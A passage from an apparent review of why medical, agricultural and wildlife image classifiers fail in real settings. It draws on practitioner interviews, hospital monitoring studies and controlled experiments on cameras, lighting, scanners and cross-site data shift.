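- **Collection.** Field partners on a US wildlife project often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded a position every hour instead of every five minutes. On an Indian health project, 25–30% of the recordings were under ten minutes long and useless for analysis, because doctors did not want to run the test for so long.
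- **Selection.** An Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks had never entered the data.
- **Labelling.** A developer working with insurance claims estimated that 10–15% of the past decisions used as labels were wrong. Two people could also judge the same claim differently.

Pay explains some of the poor data collection. Nurses, farmers and patrollers often had to gather data on top of their ordinary work, without adequate pay. One Indian community health worker, who told a company founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of effort, eventually lost the motivation to collect good data. But high financial incentives sometimes led to over-sampling, which skewed the data. A few field workers made up data.

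Developers who suspect drift may be unable to trace it if nobody recorded which device took each picture, when, or in what weather. Among the practitioners, 20.8% described failures caused by poor documentation. A researcher who had compared data from American and Indian hospitals thought this missing information hurt generalisation more than data quality did. Two developers who collected data in a Nordic ocean took notes detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break. That entry later helped them diagnose a fault and save much of the dataset.

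### Why failures took years to appear

Failures caused by conditions in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always surfaced after deployment. In some cases the model failed completely or the project was abandoned.

The delay could come from temporal drift, as when a camera goes out of adjustment after working well for two years, or from setting drift that nobody noticed for two years. The paper doesn't separate these cases. Regular servicing would help with temporal drift, while a test at the clinic before it opens would catch setting drift.

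The practitioners also explained why they had not looked sooner. Careful work on data brings little credit because publications and jobs go to people who build new models, a complaint that gave the paper its title. University courses use small, clean datasets and rarely teach students how to collect their own. Yet 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared.

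### What the developers did about it

A few practitioners consistently checked their incoming data, often by looking at individual examples. This is slow, but a person can recognise a fingerprint on a lens without knowing the patient's diagnosis. Practitioners also watched for falls in the model's performance and retrained it, which requires recent data with correct labels. Teams often lack these labels, as *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes, and then cannot reliably tell why the data have drifted or whether the drift matters.

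In rare cases, developers deliberately put noisy or artificially altered images into the training set. The developer who had complained about unserviced eye cameras said this lowered dataset quality but made the model robust enough to ignore a bad image. Others taught operators and field partners how the system uses data, and found that operators who trusted and felt comfortable with the system produced better data. One Indian health team showed its collectors a live indicator of data quality while they worked, and quality reportedly went up. These are interview accounts of what people tried and believed in. Sambasivan and colleagues give no before-and-after accuracy figures for any of these measures, so controlled tests are needed to establish how well they work.

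### What the percentages count

The 54.7% is the share of interviewees who mentioned an AI system failing in the field, not the share of systems that fail there. The team recruited interviewees through developer communities, professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, looking for people with relevant experience. This method, called purposive sampling, is useful for finding informative cases but poor for estimating how common they are. People with a failure to talk about may also have been more willing to take part.

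The figure counts people rather than models, so a developer with one failure in ten projects counts the same as one whose projects all failed, and the two ocean researchers who described the same project count as two. It covers air-quality sensors and buried water meters as well as cameras. Nobody measured how much accuracy fell. The practitioner who said that models "can fail completely" when a camera moves may well be right, but gave no error rate.

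The interviews are much better evidence about causes. A test set will include dusty pictures only if somebody thought of dust, and one credible account is enough reason to test for it. The interviews are also good evidence about delay and neglect, which rarely show up in test results. Later studies found similar complaints. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites interviews with 13 practitioners, who named unreliable drift detection among their difficulties. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites ten dataset specialists at one organisation who considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it.

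### Who watches the model in a hospital

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 21 experts, 19 of them in the US. The experts were ten clinical informaticists (who manage a hospital's data systems), five legal or ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all of them knew about drift, and one computer scientist said that even a change of scanner seemed to affect whether a model could identify the same condition. Yet the researchers found no structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic centres.

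They call this a responsibility vacuum because many professions help to put a model into use, but none takes responsibility for checking it afterwards. A machine-learning researcher said that checking wasn't a researcher's role and that hospital IT teams were already overwhelmed by old software. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every error with sending off every player in a football team except the goalkeeper. Nurses may notice individual mistakes, but if one sees a mistake in March and another sees a similar one in June, perhaps nobody will connect them.

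In one account, a laboratory data system, not an AI model, produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. Where staff did monitor models, the checks were often basic. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check once a year.

Owens and colleagues go further and argue that some of this ignorance is strategic, because a hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. Their interviews support a weaker claim. Participants said that colleagues knew about the problems but put speed first, for fear of being "left behind". The 21 participants all had some involvement in academic research, and many were recruited through personal contacts, so it is harder to establish from their accounts whether hospitals avoid monitoring to escape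 liability.

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early evaluation. The usual method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, which many participants did not have time to do. Some hospitals give radiologists a button to agree or disagree with the AI, but one participant pointed out that people tend to click it mostly when the AI is wrong. An error rate calculated from those clicks would be too high. The participants also recommended rechecking a model after any change in hardware or software.

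A large survey gives a more favourable picture. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored it after installation, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know". The answers were self-reported, about half of the invited hospitals responded, and the questions concerned models built into electronic health records, not image classifiers specifically. The survey and the interviews may both be right, since a hospital could count a yearly check as monitoring while an expert considers it inadequate. The survey also found that 74% of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluating AI, which might mean that oversight is thorough or that each body leaves the work to another.

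*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed for its own use. The team began releasing them in 2019 but started monitoring them in earnest only in spring 2024. Its weekly counts showed that one algorithm, which maps nerve fibres in brain scans, had stopped running. Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, and the routing software no longer recognised them.

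Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on scans from new photon-counting CT scanners. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique until the 2024 annual review, when the team traced them to the larger images and thinner slices that the new scanners often produced. Without the algorithm's output, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Staff could report these failures because no output arrived. A plausible but wrong outline would have been harder to notice, though the team's monitoring now also raises an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time.

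## Controlled experiments: the same subject under different cameras and light

Controlled experiments can measure how much dust, lamps and camera software each reduce accuracy, because they keep the subject and its correct label the same and change only how the image is captured. Developers blame all three for failures in the field, but the size of each effect cannot be determined from their accounts.

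### From light to pixels

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides image capture into four steps: light reaches the camera, the sensor turns it into an electrical signal, software processes the signal, and the camera writes the final image. The order matters because software cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded.

The lens spreads the light from each point of the subject over a small patch of the sensor. Poor focus widens the patch, so each pixel becomes an average of its neighbours. Suppose a haemorrhage one pixel wide has a value of 40 on a background of 120. If the lens spreads the light from each point evenly over nine pixels, the haemorrhage becomes a nine-pixel patch with a value of about 111, and the contrast drops from 80 to 9. A wider aperture (the opening in the lens) lets in more light but keeps less of the scene's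 depth in focus.

Light arrives as separate photons, at random times. If a pixel receives 10,000 photons on average, the count will vary by about 100, or 1%, from one picture to the next. If it receives 100 on average, the count will vary by about 10, or 10%, which is why pictures taken in dim rooms look grainy. Raising the ISO setting brightens the picture by amplifying the signal, but this also amplifies the grain.

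Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the sensor. Photographers measure it in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the light. Suppose three patches of retina give raw values of 100, 150 and 200 on a scale that ends at 255. One more stop would make them 200, 300 and 400, but the camera records 200, 255 and 255. Two of the patches now look identical, and darkening the picture afterwards will not separate them. A slower shutter admits more light but also blurs anything that moves.

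White balance corrects for the colour of the lamp by multiplying the red, green and blue values by different factors so that a grey object looks grey. A grey card recorded as 200 red, 160 green and 100 blue needs factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.6. If the camera estimates the lamp's colour wrongly, every colour in the picture shifts, and a classifier that relies on redness may overestimate or underestimate the amount of disease.

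Sharpening takes the difference between each pixel and the local average and adds it to the pixel. If the average covers three pixels, a row of 100, 100, 200, 200 becomes 100, 67, 233, 200. The edge looks crisper, but the subject didn't have the dark and bright rims now beside it. Compression then shrinks the file. JPEG, the most common format, divides the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Faint detail can vanish, and the edges of the blocks can become visible.

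### Damage added by computer

The easiest experiment is to imitate this damage in software, using existing photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this with the ImageNet test photographs to create ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Most imitate a physical cause, such as the noise of a dim scene, a camera that moves during the shot, fog, or ice crystals on the lens. The pixelated photographs on which D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks diverged came from this set.

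Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network against AlexNet, an early network from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

ResNet-50, a newer network, had an average corruption error of 76.7%. Its score was 57% for changes in brightness but 89% for frosted-glass blur, where it was hardly better than AlexNet. Its improvement on clean photographs was much larger, with error falling from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error to leave only the errors added by corruption, the newer networks had no advantage, so they made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because they were more accurate overall.

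With this design, researchers can control the damage to the images exactly, and anyone can repeat the experiment. But the result applies to the field only if the software imitates real cameras well, which the experiment cannot test.

### Five phones in front of a screen

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen, in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed all of them from five angles. The same network, with the same weights, then classified the photographs.

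Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14–17% of the pictures, the network classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this share instability. Suppose two phones each photograph the same 100 pictures, and the network is right about pictures 1 to 60 on one phone and pictures 9 to 68 on the other. Both phones score 60%, but for 16 pictures the network is right on only one of them. Similarly, two clinics with different cameras could report the same sensitivity but miss different patients.

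The team then looked for the cause by changing one stage at a time, starting from unprocessed photographs taken by two of the phones.

| What changed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Processing software (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |

They also sent one fixed set of image files to five phones to test whether the phones' processors and operating systems mattered. Instability was 0.64%, and it disappeared when the files were in PNG format, so the phones probably differed only in how they decoded JPEG files.

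Cidon and colleagues conclude that processing and compression explain most of the instability, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they ran unprocessed images from both phones through the same converter, instability fell by only 11.5% of its previous level. They suggest that phones may process even "raw" images before outputting them. Another possibility is that Photoshop and ImageMagick differ more than the software in two phones does, and that lenses and sensors cause more of the instability than the table indicates. The experiment did not test lenses or sensors separately.

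Labels could change even between photographs from the same phone. The network labeled one photograph of a water bottle as a bubble and another as a water bottle, although they were taken about a second apart and nobody touched the phone. Most pictures with unstable labels got low confidence scores, so a small change was enough to alter the label. A noticeable minority got very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

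### Real lamps and camera settings

Baek and colleagues varied both the camera's settings and the light, which Cidon and colleagues had kept constant. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off, at many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy on the test half of the pictures, each photographed at 27 manual settings and five times on automatic exposure under each lighting condition.

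| Network | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The two lower networks are much larger than the others and learned from far more images. They lost less on automatic exposure, but still 10 to 16 points. EfficientNet-B0 has less than a hundredth of OpenCLIP-h's parameters, yet it was more accurate at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h was on automatic. That comparison favors the small network, because Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing which one gave the most correct answers. A clinic would have to choose a setting without knowing the correct answers.

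Some of the pictures that worked best for the network were so pale that a person could hardly make out the subject. People could also read some pictures from the worst settings quite well, which means those pictures still contained the information needed to identify the subject, but the network could not use it. An operator who judges a picture by eye may therefore accept one that the classifier will get wrong.

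ImageNet-ES also tests whether simulated image damage is a good substitute for real damage. Adding heavy digital distortion to ResNet-50's training pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C, which uses simulated damage, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have chosen the network that did slightly worse with a real camera.

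The set-up may partly explain the poor results on automatic exposure. A glowing screen in a dark room is an unusual subject for a light meter, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen does not reflect light as a solid object does. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed real objects instead. They arranged ten kinds of object, including cups, keyboards and backpacks, into 100 scenes on a grey cloth and lit them at two levels, roughly equivalent to an overcast day and twilight. Using a camera on a tripod, they worked through its settings and took 37,558 usable photographs.

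Automatic exposure worked well in this experiment. The 23 classifiers tested were most accurate within about two stops of the camera's automatic setting, and eight of the ten best matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy in that range. Only two of the 23 matched or exceeded it across all exposures. Underexposure reduced accuracy more than overexposure. The collapse in accuracy under automatic exposure in ImageNet-ES therefore probably should not be generalised to ordinary scenes, but bad exposure reduced accuracy in both experiments.

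Kotseruba and Tsotsos also compared photographs with the same exposure but different shutter and aperture settings. A slow shutter with a narrow aperture can admit as much light as a fast shutter with a wide one, and the two pictures look nearly alike. The models' results still varied between such pictures. Part of the loss came from the age of ImageNet rather than from the camera. Most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009, and nearly all the classifiers did badly at recognizing modern mobile phones.

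*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes how the Baek group has since replaced its screen with printed pictures under six lighting conditions. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) report that choosing camera settings to suit the network improved accuracy on both the printed pictures and the screen, so the effect of settings is not limited to screens.

### The same tissue on several scanners

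A pathology slide holds a thin slice of stained tissue that stays the same between scans, so a laboratory can scan the same subject on different machines. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses PLISM, a collection of tissue from 46 organs in 13 stainings, each scanned on seven machines, which makes 91 versions. Because one slice can't be stained in 13 ways, the stainings use neighbouring slices, which makes the comparison between stains less strict than the comparison between scanners.

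These experiments used foundation models, which developers pre-train on a large, varied dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers called features. In PLISM, the features from different scanners formed clouds that were similar in shape but different in position, as if each scanner had added its own roughly constant offset to every image's features.

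An offset of this kind would have a specific effect on a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write f for the features, w for the weights and δ for the scanner's offset:

new score = w · (f + δ) = old score + w · δ

The last term is the same for every patient, so this is the uniform shift in scores that spoils calibration but leaves AUC unchanged. There is some evidence of this shift in real scans. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which scanning the same slides on different scanners left AUC largely stable but shifted calibration. Larger models were not reliably more robust in that study, unlike in the experiments with everyday photographs.

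The offset is probably only part of the effect. The paper that describes it also argues that correcting for a scanner requires changes deep inside the model, which would be unnecessary if subtracting a constant were enough. It tests this on another collection, SCORPION, where the model has to match a patch of tissue from one scanner to the same patch in images from the others. A model that is sensitive to the scanner may instead match it to a neighbouring patch from the original scanner.

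*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) likewise found scanner bias in foundation models on a multi-scanner dataset. An older paper, Aubreville's *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021), suggests much larger losses. Aubreville trained models to find dividing cells in breast tumours and scored them by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.683 for models tested on the scanner they were trained on and 0.325 for models trained on a single other scanner. The comparison used 200 tumours but did not match slides across scanners, so differences between tumours may explain part of the gap. Aubreville also estimated how much the scanners' images differed, using a measure derived from the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but the estimate did not reflect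 the loss in performance.

### One CT scan, two reconstructions

Living patients are harder to image twice, because a second X-ray exposes them to more radiation. Soliman's comparison of soft and sharp reconstruction kernels avoided a second scan by reconstructing both images from the same raw CT data, so even the patient's breathing was the same in both.

The average change in a nodule's measured diameter is 0.27 mm, which is smaller than the 0.41 mm of variation that Soliman expects between repeat scans. A doctor could not tell this shift from ordinary variation in a single patient. It matters because a hospital that switches kernels applies the change to every patient at once.

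Soliman also compared kernels on scanners from four manufacturers, using 737 nodules. Switching from a soft to a sharp kernel moved the detector's features in nearly the same direction on all four (cosine similarity 0.91–0.96, where 1 means identical directions). A hospital may therefore be able to learn something about its own scanner from tests on another make. The result so far covers only the internal features of one detector, and nobody has shown that errors in measured size carry over in the same way.

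The study also compared a simulated change of kernel with a real one. The simulated change altered the measured diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change did, but it altered the fine texture of the image only about an eighth as much. No single adjustment of the simulation's strength would therefore have made it match the real change on both measures.

### Blood cells from four collections

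Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 pre-trained models on images of white blood cells. They kept each model's weights frozen and trained only a simple classifier on its features, using images from one collection and one type of scanner. They then tested the classifiers on three other collections, one of which used a smartphone attached to a microscope.

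The collections contain different cells from different patients and laboratories, with different stains, so the experiment cannot isolate the scanner's effect. It does show how much a test on familiar images can overstate performance, even for recent models. On held-out cells from the training collection, every model had an F1 score between 0.98 and 0.997, averaged over five cell types. On the other collections, the scores fell by 34–72%. DinoBloom-L had the highest score on the held-out cells but came tenth of 15 on the collection from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, with 0.552. Its developers had used that collection in pre-training. RedDino, a model built mainly for red blood cells, had the highest score on the Munich collection, 0.704.

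The classifiers' confidence did not fall, and the average gap between their confidence and their actual accuracy grew from 0.4 to 35 percentage points. The errors were also unevenly spread across cell types. The medium-sized DinoBloom model correctly identified only 16% of the Munich lymphocytes and labelled 57% of them as neutrophils, while DINOv2-B, a general-purpose model, correctly identified 82%. Laboratories count these cells to help diagnose infections and leukaemia, so consistently mistaking one type for another would bias the counts in one direction.

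Sharma and Tapadiva found that a simple classifier could tell from the features which of the four collections a cell came from with 99.7% accuracy, even though the types of cell were equally common in each. They call this recognising the scanner, but each scanner was used for only one collection, so the classifier could just as well have been recognising the stain. Removing the three directions in the features that best separated the collections raised the F1 score on new collections by 0.063 on average, without lowering it on the training collection. The cell classifiers had therefore relied partly on features specific to their training collection.

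Changing the stain colours digitally to try to reproduce the failure hardly affected DinoBloom's results, though the same models collapsed on real images from the Munich scanner.

### Generated images compared with real scanners

Simple edits such as brightening and blurring may not reproduce the effect of a new scanner, which changes many properties of an image together. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to learn those changes from examples. The model encodes a mammogram as a compact code. The researchers then replace the scanner's name with another, and the model regenerates the image from the same code. The result is a counterfactual, an estimate of how that breast would have looked on the other machine.

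For mammography, the team trained nine classifiers (three network designs, three random starts each) to grade breast density in four categories, using images from one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions. The team then measured the change in AUC on real images from three other scanners and checked how well two kinds of simulation had predicted it: the counterfactuals, and five ordinary edits to gamma (the brightness of the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

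The ordinary edits predicted almost no loss, but the real scanners caused substantial drops. The counterfactuals correctly predicted the direction of the change for 96% of the 27 classifier-scanner pairs, but underestimated its size. The table gives the average error of the predicted change in AUC.

| New scanner | Best ordinary edit | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|
| Senograph 2000D | 0.033 | 0.031 |
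| Lorad Selenia | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The counterfactuals were clearly better for one of the three scanners. On the 2000D, where they understated the loss most, they were hardly more accurate than a gamma change. The 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the real changes were losses, so predicting a loss every time would have scored well too.

Chest X-rays were a harder test of predicting whether performance would rise or fall. Classifiers trained to detect pneumonia on one manufacturer's images did worse on Philips machines but better on those made by IDC. The counterfactuals predicted the direction correctly in every case, including the improvement, which the ordinary edits missed. Tests that only degrade images will not predict such improvements. Across all the classifiers, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93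 for the counterfactuals and 0.30 for the best ordinary edit.

The real images in these comparisons came from different patients. Stammel and colleagues matched the groups by breast density, or by age and pneumonia for the chest X-rays, but other differences between the patients could have contributed to the effect they attribute to the scanner. Training the generator also requires images from the new scanner, though not diagnoses. A hospital could use the method for a machine that is already common elsewhere, but not for one that has just come on the market.

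### How often, and in what combination

An experiment that changes one thing can establish that a camera, a lamp or a kernel causes errors. To predict the error rate in a clinic, staff would also need to know how often each change occurs there. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of good pictures, 15% of overexposed ones and 60% of blurred ones. If 40% of a clinic's pictures are overexposed and 2% are blurred, the overall error rate is 13%. In a clinic with the same share of overexposed pictures but 20% blurred, it is 22%, even though the error rate for each kind of picture is the same.

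Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness includes the probability of meeting each corruption. Their benchmark has no data on these probabilities, so it gives all 15 types equal weight, and ice on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression. Records of real frequencies are poor. Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked for camera settings in 13 well-known image collections containing 1.3 billion pictures, and could recover shutter speed, aperture and ISO for only 3.3%. Between 50% and 80% of pictures came from automatic modes, and the settings clustered around a few common values. These are mostly photographs from the web, so they show what networks train on but very little about the pictures taken in places such as eye clinics.

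Several changes together can do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the phone experiments, a change of file format made 9.7% of pictures unstable and a change of processing software 14.1%, which add up to about 24%. Yet differences between whole phones, which included lens and sensor too, made only 14–17% unstable. This is probably because the same borderline pictures are affected by more than one of the changes. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of photographs.

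Changes can also amplify each other's effects. In ImageNet-ES, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by at most 4.4 points when the camera set its own exposure, but by up to 18.2 points when the settings were fixed. A clinic that locks its camera's settings to keep its pictures consistent may therefore become more sensitive to the light in the room. The photographic experiments also kept the camera on a tripod or a mount, whereas in a clinic somebody has to aim it at a patient who blinks and decide whether to retake the picture.

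## Tests on images from other places: crops, wildlife and hospitals

A farm or clinic differs from the laboratory in many ways at once, so an experiment that changes one lamp or camera setting cannot measure the total effect. Researchers can measure it by training a classifier on images from one place and testing it on existing images from another. Because no new photographs are needed, a test can include hundreds of thousands of images, taken under the combinations of light, equipment and habit that occur in practice. But the second collection also shows different leaves, animals or patients, which may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the camera.

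The result is usually a gap: the model's accuracy on held-out images from the training place, minus its accuracy on the images from elsewhere.

### Leaves on a plain sheet

PlantVillage is a public collection of about 54,000 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops. Its makers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with one digital camera. Each of the 38 labels names a crop and either a disease or "healthy". In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained networks on these pictures. The best network correctly classified 99.35% of the held-out pictures. Even a network trained on only a fifth of the collection correctly classified 98.2% of the rest.

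They trained the model on pictures of leaves with the background cut out, and it scored 99.2% on held-out pictures of the same kind. They then gathered 121 leaf pictures through an image search, from sources such as agricultural advisory services, and one of them checked the pictures by eye. The model classified 38 of these correctly, or 31.4%. With only 121 pictures, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, much smaller than the 68-point fall in accuracy.

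The model's 31.4% accuracy is well above the 2.6% expected from random guessing among 38 labels, but that baseline is too low for growers, who know which crop they planted. For the nine crops with at least two possible labels, someone who knew the crop and guessed among its labels would be right 27.3% of the time. The model was right 47.8% of the time when it was also given the crop.

Mohanty and colleagues thought that more images, and more varied ones, would be enough to raise the accuracy substantially. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, doubted this and tested whether the backgrounds alone could predict the labels. He reduced every picture to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, which show only background. A simple classifier trained on 80% of these reduced pictures correctly labelled 49.0% of the rest. The same test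 on handwritten digits, which have uniform backgrounds, gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

An empty corner of a photo can predict potato blight if the blighted leaves were photographed under distinctive conditions. Suppose a photographer took all the pictures of blighted potato leaves on one cloudy afternoon, using one background sheet. A model could then identify the disease from the tone of the sheet. Noyan calls this capture bias. Cutting out the background removes only part of the clue, because the same light falls on the leaf. This may be why the model trained on cut-out leaves still did so badly on pictures from elsewhere.

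Noyan tried to confirm this by measuring how blurred each picture was and predicting the label from that one number. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole pictures and 10.0% for leaves alone, so removing the background made little difference. This evidence is weaker because he compares both figures with 2.6%, which is the right baseline only if all 38 labels are equally common. If one label accounted for a tenth of the pictures, a program could reach 10% by always choosing it. This problem matters much less for the 49% result, but even that result shows only that a shortcut was available. A network that sees the whole leaf may not use it.

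Adding field pictures to a training set can create a new shortcut. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 labels, of which 18 had only field pictures, 28 had only laboratory pictures and 12 had both. A classifier trained on it can learn that a leaf photographed against soil has one of only 30 labels, which raises its score on the ordinary test. But a farmer whose crop has one of the 28 laboratory-only diseases will also photograph it against soil, and the background will then make the classifier less likely to identify the disease correctly.

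*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing every model on the original picture, the leaf alone and the background alone, then combining the results into one coefficient. It presents this as the first measurement of background bias in plant disease recognition, although Noyan had published one four years earlier. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) looks for similar bias in eight public collections, including pictures of cassava, sugarcane, weeds and flowers.

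### Twenty camera traps

Camera traps allow a tighter comparison than the leaf test, which changed nearly everything at once. A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by an animal's heat or movement, so no photographer chooses the moment or frames the subject. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 traps in the American Southwest, labelled with 15 kinds of animal. Because all the traps were in one region, the species stayed the same from one location to the next.

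The team trained a network on pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations. It then tested the network on pictures taken on odd days at the same ten locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The team used the twentieth location to help decide when to stop training. Alternating the days kept the seasons balanced. Splitting the pictures at a single date would have mixed temporal drift with setting drift, because vegetation and animal numbers change over time. The table gives the share of pictures or sequences that the network labelled wrongly, leaving out pictures with no animal.

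| What the network saw | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, most confident frame of a sequence | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Animal cut out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Animal cut out, most confident frame of a sequence | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping the images to the animal halved the gap in error rate between familiar and new locations, from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably caused a good part of it. Even with cropping, the error rate more than doubled at new locations. A tight crop still contains some background, and light, angle and distance also vary between locations. The hardware varies too, since some camera traps used infrared at night and others a white flash. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so differences in how common each animal was are unlikely to explain the gap.

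People had drawn the boxes around the animals, but a working system would have to find the animals itself. Changing location affected finding animals much less than naming them. One detector's average precision, which is higher when it finds more animals with fewer false alarms, fell from 77% at familiar locations to 70% at new ones. When the team used the most confident frame of each sequence, the score was about 84–85% at both.

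In further runs with cut-out animals, using all the available pictures from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Curves that fit the results loosely suggest that a species needs about 10,000 training pictures to reach the same error rate at new locations as 500 pictures achieve at familiar ones. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, but Beery and colleagues expected many more locations to narrow the gap between familiar and new ones.

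The later benchmark *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten tests of distribution shift from real applications. One uses 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps around the world, with more than 200 of the traps in the training set. The score is F1 averaged over 182 species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The score was 47.0 on new pictures from the training traps and 31.0 on pictures from other traps. These scores are not comparable with the error rates from the Southwest, but a gap between familiar and new locations clearly remained with twenty times as many training locations.

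Moving to another region usually changes the species too. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region, because of both new backgrounds and species missing from the model's training data. *WildIng* (2026) uses one image collection from the African savanna and one from the semi-arid southwestern US, which differ in habitat, species and probably cameras. Testing across such different regions is closer to what a conservation group faces when it downloads someone else's model, but it makes the cause of any errors harder to find.

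### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran the best-documented early test in medicine, published in 2018 as *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested how well each detected pneumonia. The table gives the AUCs, all measured on images not used in training.

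| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on a single source did worse on each other's images. Their drops in performance at Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real loss. Resetting the threshold would not correct the drop in performance. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases, and the Mount Sinai network then correctly ruled out pneumonia in 43% of the X-rays without it at its own hospital, but in only 17.5% at the NIH.

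The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts separately. The mixed score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays had the label, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of the pairs in the mixed set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the reverse was true in fewer than 2%. A program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

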